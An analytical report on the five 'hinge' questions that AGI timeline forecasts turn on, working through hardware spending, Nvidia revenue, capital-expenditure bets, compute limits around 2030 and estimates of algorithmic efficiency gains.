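# Five quantities that AGI timeline forecasts depend on, from hardware spending to regulation

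## The five pivots and the dispute behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human professionals. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, illustrated the extremes with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AGI might be two or three years away, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it could still be more than a hundred years away.

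An AGI forecast is usually a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A median of 2035 can leave wide uncertainty, since the same forecaster may give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2060.

In 2025 charlieoneill, in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, tried to reduce the disagreement to a handful of things that anyone can measure. The author posts under that user name on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. The five questions, which the post calls pivots or hinges, are in plain words:

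1. Which growth curve should a forecaster extend into the future: spending on hardware, the efficiency of algorithms, or revenue from AI?
2. Can AI improve its own software faster than companies can install new chips?
3. How much economic value does computing power yield once AI agents work reliably, and does that value jump or creep upwards?
4. Does automating half of the essential tasks set off runaway growth, or do the remaining tasks hold the whole economy back?
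5. How much do safety worries, regulation and shortages in the supply chain slow things down?

The post also gives a rule for combining the answers. With optimistic answers (the ones that bring AGI nearer) to three pivots, "your median forecast collapses into the 2026–2029 range"; with pessimistic answers to any two, the median drifts past 2040. The wording is softer near the end of the post, where two pessimistic answers "probably" push the date into the 2040s and three optimistic ones make the late 2020s "credible". The softer version fits better with charlieoneill's concession in the same passage that the pivots depend on one another, since continued growth in hardware and algorithms makes self-improving software more plausible, and strong regulation could cancel the effect of everything else. The rule also has a logical problem, because a forecaster with three optimistic and two pessimistic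 answers meets both conditions.

Each pivot is paired with a bet on an observable outcome that would support one side or the other. A reader opened a market on each of the five at the forecasting site Manifold. The author openly leans towards the long-timeline side on the choice of curve and on self-improving software.

### The positions that the post compares

*AI 2027* presents the short-timeline view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and they published it through the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its best models to speed up its own research. In early 2026 AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March,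 when the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The multiplier is 10 by June and about 50 by September, and in December 2027 OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The stock of chips grows only at its normal pace throughout. Because the scenario attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more compute, a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic work produces roughly a fivefold speed-up overall. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the pivot about self-improving software. Without it, the forecast would have to rely on the straight-line trends used for 2025 and 2026.

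The year in the title is a mode, not a median, which matters for a post whose rule is about medians. In a note of November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later; Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive earlier than the present but could take many decades. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland did not sound much attached to the distinction. He said that the team had tried to depict what seemed most likely on the large questions, including timelines, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Still, comparing "2027" with somebody else's median of 2045 overstates the disagreement by some years.

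A reader of the post complained that it has surprisingly few technical cruxes and doesn't mention time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The complaint is fair. The forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027 started from the trend in time horizons, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It extended this trend, then added estimates of how far the test tasks differ from real work. The reply in the comments was that task length correlates too weakly with actual use in remote jobs to settle much. That may be true, but the first pivot still leaves out the curve that its main short-timeline example relies on.

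Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI, published his essay on 26 April 2025, three weeks after the scenario. His median was about 20 years until AI automates all remote work, with around a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He based this mainly on extrapolating the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in US wages, which he scaled up to roughly $20 trillion worldwide. He assumed that AI would have taken over this work by the time Nvidia's revenue reached that sum. That would take seven or eight years if the revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if it followed the straight line he saw from early 2023 onwards. He found the exponential unrealistic and the straight line too pessimistic, so he settled on a path in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

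A separate estimate in the same essay points to a similar date. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that if chips keep improving at present rates, $10 trillion a year will buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. Both estimates are loose, and he says so about the second. A sudden acceleration driven by software alone would make both wrong, and he gave that about a 10% chance over the following decade. He called his own arguments against it "not very strong", though the essay's conclusion depends on them.

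The other long-timeline text, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (Ramani and Wang, 2023), is older. It starts from the fact that trend growth in GDP per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity and the internet. (The post calls Wang "Zhendong Zheng", but the byline gives Arjun Ramani, a correspondent at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind.) Their central idea, taken from the economist William Baumol, is that the sectors that fail to improve limit the growth of the whole economy. In their toy economy people write think-pieces and construct buildings. Because an essay is a poor substitute for a house, making writing a hundred times faster may only double the size of the economy. Similarly, if AI summarises research papers but a human still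 has to pipette the fluids, the pipetting limits how fast the research can go. They also list unsolved technical problems, above all in robotics, and social ones, such as the London Underground drivers who keep their jobs decades after engineers could have replaced them wholly or in part.

Ramani and Wang give no date and explicitly do not rule out explosive growth, so the post's rule overstates their claim when it turns their essay into a forecast of the 2040s or later. Some of their technical evidence is also out of date. They cited a warning that high-quality training text might run out by 2026, but *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, says that training models on their own checked solutions has largely removed that bottleneck. The argument from Baumol would hold even if every item on the technical list were wrong.

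### What each side is forecasting

These authors have different events in mind, and some of the distance between their dates comes from that alone.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines AGI by capability, as AI that could "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which also requires enough computing power to run copies for everyone who now does the job. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a stricter standard. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of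 the useful non-physical tasks. It must also do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so a system that many people would call AGI could be too expensive to qualify.

AGI can also mean the replacement of workers, as in Erdil's criterion of full automation of remote work. This is harder to achieve than a capability, because real jobs involve much that no test covers.

The most demanding definition requires an economic transformation. Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ramani and Wang also judge AI by its observed economic effect rather than by a list of tasks, because, they argue, nobody knows in advance which tasks will matter. AI could outperform every professional who works at a desk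 and still not meet their definition if building sites and hospitals went on much as before.

Erdil is a rare case of one person answering two versions of the question. His median for remote work was about 20 years away, or around 2045. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for US economic growth above 5% a year at about 2055 to 2060. Changing the version moves his date by ten to fifteen years with no change in his view of the technology, and the dates the post is meant to explain are about twenty years apart. charlieoneill also switches between meanings. The title refers to AGI, the closing version of the rule refers to "full-replacement timelines", and the bet on partial automation is about GDP.

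### Effective compute and a reference calculation

Putting different numbers into a simple calculation shows how much the answer to each pivot matters. The usual unit is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. In an example from Open Philanthropy's report, one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year.

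The post also makes the trend that short-timeline forecasters want to extend look much less steep than it is. Among the premises that both camps supposedly share, charlieoneill lists six doublings of training compute between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which is a factor of 64. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues give 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so by their figures the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone was about that large. 80,000 Hours puts the whole increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including better algorithms, at about 300,000-fold, or eighteen doublings.

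Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten. Growth rates that multiply in ordinary terms then simply add:

years to AGI = gap in orders of magnitude / (log10 of yearly compute growth + log10 of yearly algorithmic gain)

The gap is the amount by which effective compute still has to grow. Davidson's best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, to get from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that can perform all of them. He thought anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude was plausible. He says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% the economy might already be changing beyond recognition.

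If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, the gap closes in about 3.4 years. The base-10 logarithms of 5 and 3 are 0.70 and 0.48, so effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and 4 / 1.18 is 3.4. Of the resulting 10,000-fold increase, a factor of about 240 would come from more raw operations in the largest training run, and the remaining factor of 42 from better algorithms.

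This is an illustration, not a forecast. The crossing begins when AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and nobody has established when that is or was. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them, and he estimated that it would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to reach 1%. 80,000 Hours puts the yearly revenue of frontier models in 2026 at over $100 billion, which would still fall short, although revenue follows actual use and could lag far behind what the models can do. Davidson's report also illustrates why the answer shouldn't be read as a date, since his full model gives a median of about three years for the crossing, while the same framework gives a median year of 2043 for AGI.

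The assumption of constant speed is also doubtful. In Open Philanthropy's report, the simplest version of the calculation takes eight years to close the same gap of 4. Davidson expected progress to start at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and fall to 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run. Modelling the bottlenecks more carefully lengthened the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy as it improves cut it to 5, and sampling over the uncertain inputs brought the median down to about 3. This is close to the 3.4 years above only by coincidence, because the reference calculation uses faster trends and includes no feedback from AI.

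Of the three inputs, the gap has the least evidence behind it and the most influence. At the same growth rates, a gap of 1 takes ten months to cross and a gap of 8 takes almost seven years. Even so, no value in Davidson's range puts AGI near the 2040s. For a gap of 4 to take twenty years, growth in effective compute would have to slow from its recent twelvefold a year to 1.6-fold, and for a gap of 8, to about 2.5-fold. Somebody who expects AGI in the 2040s therefore has to think that growth will fall far below the trends, that the 20% mark is still far off, or that effective compute measures the wrong thing.

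Erdil holds a version of that last view. In his experience, important software innovations take large amounts of compute to discover, and many work only at large scale, so "algorithmic efficiency" does not keep rising by itself. If he is right, the two terms in the denominator are linked, and a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress. 80,000 Hours, which is much more sympathetic to short timelines, also doubts that investment and research staff can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

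The pivots affect different parts of the formula. Regulation, supply limits and the choice of curve determine the two growth rates. Self-improving software would make the algorithmic term rise over time instead of staying at 0.48. Revenue per chip determines whether anyone can pay for the 240-fold larger training run. Partial automation matters a great deal if AGI means an economic transformation, but hardly affects the calculation if AGI means a capability.

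## Hardware spending: is it still growing exponentially?

Hardware spending is the easiest of the first pivot's three curves to follow, because listed companies publish it every quarter. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) build data centres and fill them with chips. They report the cost as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), and much of it goes to Nvidia. They use the chips themselves or rent them to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which divide the computing power between serving customers, running experiments and training new models. Only the computing power used for training enters the formula for effective compute directly.

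AI companies rarely publish that part any more, so forecasters use financial figures instead. Erdil preferred Nvidia's revenue because the company reports it every quarter and sells to large technology firms and other buyers as well as to AI labs. charlieoneill bases the first bet on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but calls it a flawed measure without explaining why. One flaw is that revenue rises when Nvidia merely charges more. Another is that it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

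Growth in computing power equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. The largest data-centre operators had been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power they buy should therefore grow about 2.5-fold each year (1.7 × 1.49). Epoch AI's direct estimate for all AI chips sold is also 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off the first rush for Nvidia's H100 chip.

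Training compute has grown faster than chip sales, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. This can continue for a while because developers make their training runs about 40% longer each year and because the leading labs have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

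The fivefold rate describes past growth more reliably than current growth. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. 80,000 Hours reports that pretraining, the first phase of training, has been growing somewhat more slowly because companies got better returns from training models on problems with checkable answers.

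The computing power of the largest single site is also growing more slowly than fivefold a year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean the largest site's computing power grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Training compute can grow faster than this because a developer can spread one run over several sites.

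The post's "six doublings" between GPT-2 and GPT-4 are too few by Epoch AI's figures as well. Six doublings in four years would mean growth of 2.8 times a year. At Epoch AI's rate, six doublings take 31 months, and the 49 months between the two models would include more than nine, a factor of nearly 700. This check is rough because Epoch AI's trend begins a year after GPT-2 and describes the leading five models of the time, not OpenAI's alone. charlieoneill later calls the same six doublings "effective" compute, which would also have to include better algorithms, making the undercount even larger.

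### Nvidia's revenue since Erdil's essay

Erdil saw Nvidia's quarterly revenue rising in a straight line, by about $5 billion each quarter (about $20 billion annualised). Starting from early 2023 favoured this reading, because Nvidia's AI sales leapt that year and then settled to growth of about 70% a year. A curve drawn from the leap onwards was bound to look as if it was flattening.

Erdil's line was roughly right for a few months and then much too low. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter to January 2025, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*. Adding $5 billion a quarter gives $49.3 billion for the quarter to July 2025, slightly more than the actual $46.7 billion. For the quarter to 25 October 2026 the line gives $74.3 billion, but Nvidia reported $115.8 billion. Revenue rose by $19.6 billion in the last quarter alone, almost four times the increase Erdil's line predicts.

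Over the past year revenue has risen by about 20% every quarter, from $57.0 billion to $68.1 billion, $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and then $115.8 billion. This is exponential growth in the strict sense, and it compounds to slightly more than a doubling each year. It contradicts the compromise path that Erdil favoured, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Yearly growth was 62% in October 2025, so one doubling later it should have been near 40%, but it was 103%. A faint sign of a peak is that this was the first slip after four quarters of acceleration. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the finance chief had put growth at 106%.

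Erdil's own method now gives a date that fits poorly with his median. He assumed AI would have taken over remote work by the time Nvidia's annual revenue reached $20 trillion, which is 43 times its current annualised revenue of about $463 billion. At the present growth rate, revenue would reach that level in a little over five years, around the start of 2032. His extrapolation without any slowdown, which he dismissed as unrealistic, gave 2032 or 2033. Revenue has so far followed that path, slightly ahead of schedule.

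Nineteen months is a short test, though. Erdil's main precedent is the dotcom boom, in which internet companies' revenue doubled every year through the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, before growth slowed tenfold. Someone making his argument about the internet in 1998 would have looked wrong for two years. The record since April 2025 refutes the claim that growth in spending had already slowed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether growth will slow when spending reaches one or two trillion dollars.

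### Scoring the first bet

The short-timeline side of the bet scores a point if both Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the combined AI capital expenditure of "Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc" have doubled year on year by the fourth quarter of 2026. The result depends on the list of firms, the accounting measure and the exact quarter, none of which charlieoneill specified.

| Measure | Change on a year earlier | Doubled? |
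|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, quarter to 25 October 2026 | +110% | Yes |
| Nvidia's total revenue, quarter to January 2027, at the midpoint of guidance | +91% | No |
| The same, scaled to 13 weeks | +77% | No |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, third-quarter capital expenditure | +83% to +84% | No |
| The same four, cash spending over nine months | +93% | No |
| Alphabet and Meta only, third quarter | +99% | Almost exactly |
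| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, third quarter | +108% | Yes |

For the last completed quarter, the answer to Nvidia's half of the question is clearly yes, as data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion, more than double the $51.2 billion of a year before. But the company's next quarter, which runs to the end of January, is closer to the calendar's fourth quarter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in that quarter, which contains an extra week. Total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $68.1 billion over 13 weeks (Nvidia, 2026). The top of the forecast range would be growth of 97%, just short of doubling, and adjusting for the extra week lowers growth at the midpoint to 77%.

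Nvidia tends to beat its guidance, so a nominal doubling is still quite possible. Its revenue for the October quarter was 7% above its forecast of $108 billion. If it beat its forecast by the same margin again and data centres kept their 93% share of sales, data-centre revenue would be about $129 billion, slightly more than twice the $62.3 billion of the previous January. Revenue per week would still rise by only about 93%, because the quarter is longer than the one a year earlier. A bet on doubling could therefore be decided by the length of Nvidia's accounting quarter, which has little to do with AGI.

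The other half depends on which firms count. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four largest spenders' total at just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, reports $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which probably explains most of the gap between the two totals. Amazon's spending rose by 118%, Alphabet's by 114% and Meta's by 80%. Subtracting these three from Fitzgerald's total leaves Microsoft with growth of about 30%. Microsoft's slower growth accounts for the whole shortfall from a doubling, because the other three together more than doubled. Late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers explain only part of the shortfall. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because of them, but the four companies were about $18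 billion short of a doubling in this quarter alone. Of the three firms the post names, Google and Meta publish such figures, and together they came within a percentage point of doubling. The third, OpenAI, mostly rents its computing power. Its bill (about $50 billion in 2026, three times that of 2025) overlaps with its suppliers' spending on data centres, so adding it would count some of the same chips twice.

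Fourth-quarter spending will probably be too low to win the bet. The four companies plan to spend another $232 billion by the end of December, which would be a doubling only if they spent no more than $116 billion in the last quarter of 2025. They had already spent $113 billion in the quarter before that, and such spending was growing by about 70% that year.

On the most natural reading, the Nvidia half of the prediction has come true and the capital-expenditure half has narrowly missed. The post requires both, so the short-timeline side doesn't get its point. charlieoneill would take a miss as making the "curve-bend" story more credible, but this one doesn't. Growth of 84% a year is still exponential, and the curve would bend only if the growth rate fell, whereas it has risen from about 70%.

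The threshold also has little to do with the trend it is meant to test. If spending doubles every year and chips improve by 49% a year, companies can buy three times as much compute each year, well short of the fivefold annual growth in compute for training runs. According to charlieoneill, *AI 2027* has capital expenditure rising a hundredfold over four years, which would require it to grow by a factor of 3.2 every year. None of the companies' reported totals comes near that growth rate.

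### How the companies pay for it

Until recently the four companies could pay for all this out of their own earnings with plenty left over. In the first nine months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, 24% more than a year earlier, and they spent $497 billion on property and equipment, 93% more than a year earlier.

Free cash flow is what remains of a company's operating cash after capital expenditure. Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the four companies over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Their combined shortfall was about $45 billion, compared with a surplus of $36 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It was Meta's first negative quarter since it went public in 2012. Amazon is the extreme case. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports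 that its free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

Firms this profitable can raise outside money, and they have started to. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta plans to sell $95 billion, with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Both have stopped buying back their own shares, and Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125 billion in nine months. Nvidia also guarantees obligations of companies that use its chips. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's maximum exposure under these guarantees at $118 billion, most of it for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Because part of the demand for Nvidia's chips now depends on Nvidia's own financial support, its revenue is a somewhat worse proxy than it was when Erdil picked it.

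The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter accounts. More than half of the loss was at Alphabet, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason, so the fall isn't a clear measure of what investors think of AI spending.

The four companies have not given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. That would be growth of only about 37% from the $720 billion to $740 billion they have guided to for 2026, less than half the present rate. Nvidia is more optimistic and expects its revenue to grow by 75% in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Both forecasts can be right if other buyers make up the difference, and some of them seem ready to. Nvidia's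 data-centre sales to smaller cloud firms, industry and other enterprises nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the largest operators rose by 71%. SpaceX alone plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, after $88 billion this year.

As a rough projection, if the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and their operating cash grows by another 24%, they will need a little under $200 billion from other sources, about as much financing as Alphabet and Meta have already announced. If capital expenditure then grew by 84% the following year, the shortfall would be around $800 billion. So the companies can probably finance their spending through 2027, but another year of growth at the present rate would require much more AI revenue than they have now.

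### Why growth should slow around 2030

Even with unlimited money, some sources of growth in training compute will run out, starting with longer training runs. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

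The leading labs will also run out of chips to take over from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic used between 15% and 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. If they started with 20% of the total, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their growth would be limited by how fast the industry produces chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

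The last limit is manufacturing. AI chips already take about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones, and after one more doubling of that share, output can rise only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that from 2029 ASML could support growth of only 20% a year in chip production. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by about 50% annually, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. (Shortages of electricity and memory could bring the slowdown forward.)

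More investment could ease this manufacturing limit. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in five years, as 80,000 Hours points out, and if its customers were earning trillions from AI, they could pay it to build much faster. New factories and machines would still take years to build, so a late increase in spending would be more likely to shorten the slowdown than to prevent it.

### What a slowdown does to the date

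In the reference calculation, compute grows fivefold a year and the gap of 4 orders of magnitude closes in 3.4 years. If spending on the largest run stopped growing, compute would grow only because chips improved. Epoch AI's estimates of that improvement range from 30% to 49% a year, so 1.4x is a reasonable figure. This adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow by 0.62 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.18, and the gap would take 6.4 years to close, a delay of three years. If spending stopped growing after two more years on trend, the delay would be little more than one year, because more than half of the gap would already be closed.

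That effect is surprisingly small for a factor that supposedly determines whether AGI arrives in the 2020s or the 2040s. The reason is that the calculation assumes algorithms will keep improving at full speed while compute stalls. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does.

Their model has two parts. An AI's time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, and the only input to those experiments is compute. As in standard economic models of research, each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Once the process settles down,

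growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates. From this the three derive that the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so that if one halves, so does the other.

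Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication, that the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope everywhere. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. However, the fit flattens somewhat at the top, most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the test covered only two families. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive.

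One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress it requires comes after the slowdown begins.

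The same proportionality can go into the reference calculation, and the pivot then looks quite different.

| Yearly growth in training compute | What it stands for | Years if algorithms still improve threefold | Years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Trend since 2020 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3.6x | Runs stop getting longer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2.5x | Largest run grows only as fast as chip sales | 4.6 | 6.0 |
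| 1.5x | Lithography limits chip production | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| 1.4x | Spending is flat and only chips improve | 6.4 | 16.3 |

In the last column, a severe slowdown that began today would delay a crossing until the 2040s. No scenario in the other column delays it nearly that long. The effect of hardware spending on the date therefore depends more on whether algorithms can improve without more chips than on Nvidia's accounts.

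The last column may be too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues leave human researchers out of the main model, which doesn't affect the result as long as the number of researchers grows in proportion to compute. They also assume that AI can't replace those researchers and speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. Recent data fit poorly with strict proportionality between growth in time horizons and growth in compute, since time horizons have grown faster from 2024 onwards and Epoch AI's compute series show no matching acceleration. Based on the faster trend, 80,000 Hours expects AI to complete one-month tasks with about 80% reliability in 2028. If that is right, the milestone that Whitfill and colleagues delay by seven years would arrive before the slowdown was properly under way.

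### What would settle the pivot

Nvidia's results for the quarter to January, counted per week, will decide half of the bet, but the companies' budgets for 2027 will be more informative. The four largest would have to plan to spend about $1.3 trillion to keep growing at 84%. A plan to spend $1 trillion would be the first real slowdown in growth since the boom began, unless SpaceX and the smaller cloud firms make up the difference.

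A physical measure would be better than a financial one. Nvidia plans new prices for its next fiscal year to recover its higher costs, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so revenue could double while the number of chips grew much less. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power sold each quarter avoids this problem, and it now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that factor dropped towards 1.5 before 2028, the limits would have arrived early, and people who expect long timelines would have the evidence that Erdil thought he had in 2025.

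A training run of about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly a thousand times GPT-4's, would be a sign that the growth has continued. 80,000 Hours expects one by around 2028 if the trend holds, though a company could complete it without disclosing its size. Most of the limits are expected between 2027 and 2030, so good figures before then would only show that spending has not yet reached them.

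## Algorithmic efficiency: how fast does the compute needed for a task fall?

If chip production were constrained, the delay to AGI would depend on how fast algorithms improve and what drives the improvement, and researchers disagree widely about both. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3x to 60x a year. charlieoneill uses 1.6x. Over four years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 7 at 1.6x a year and about 13 million at 60x, so these figures almost certainly don't measure the same thing.

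Estimates of "algorithmic" progress also include gains from better training data, because published results rarely allow anyone to separate the effect of better data from that of a better training method.

### Fitting a scaling law to past models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss (its error in guessing the next word) from the size of the model and the amount of its training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to such a formula:

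loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·t)

Here N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), D is the amount of text and t is the number of years since a base year. The first factor in each term describes ordinary scaling, in which bigger models and more text lower the loss. The exponential factors lower it further every year, even if N and D stay the same. Fitting the formula to models from different years gives values for a and b, which determine how much N and D can shrink each year without raising the loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the savings in N and D multiply.

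The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate comes from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. It is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which most people round to 3x. The estimate covers only pretraining and only the period up to 2023.

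The formula assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that labs choose their compute partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the labs with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the estimate is too low, and if they use less compute than others, it is too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author co-wrote the 2024 paper, accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. It also uses updated data to calculate a much wider interval for the original estimate, 1.5x to 64x.

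Loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can fix software, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

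where k is how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires families of models that share one recipe and differ only in size. They had three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The same rise in capability would have taken e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, so the central estimate is about 6x a year.

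The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x. The first two Llama families imply 5x and 4x, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Because k is based on twelve models, 6x isn't strong evidence against 3x. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones raises the estimate to 9x (3x to 40x).

### Comparing models at equal performance

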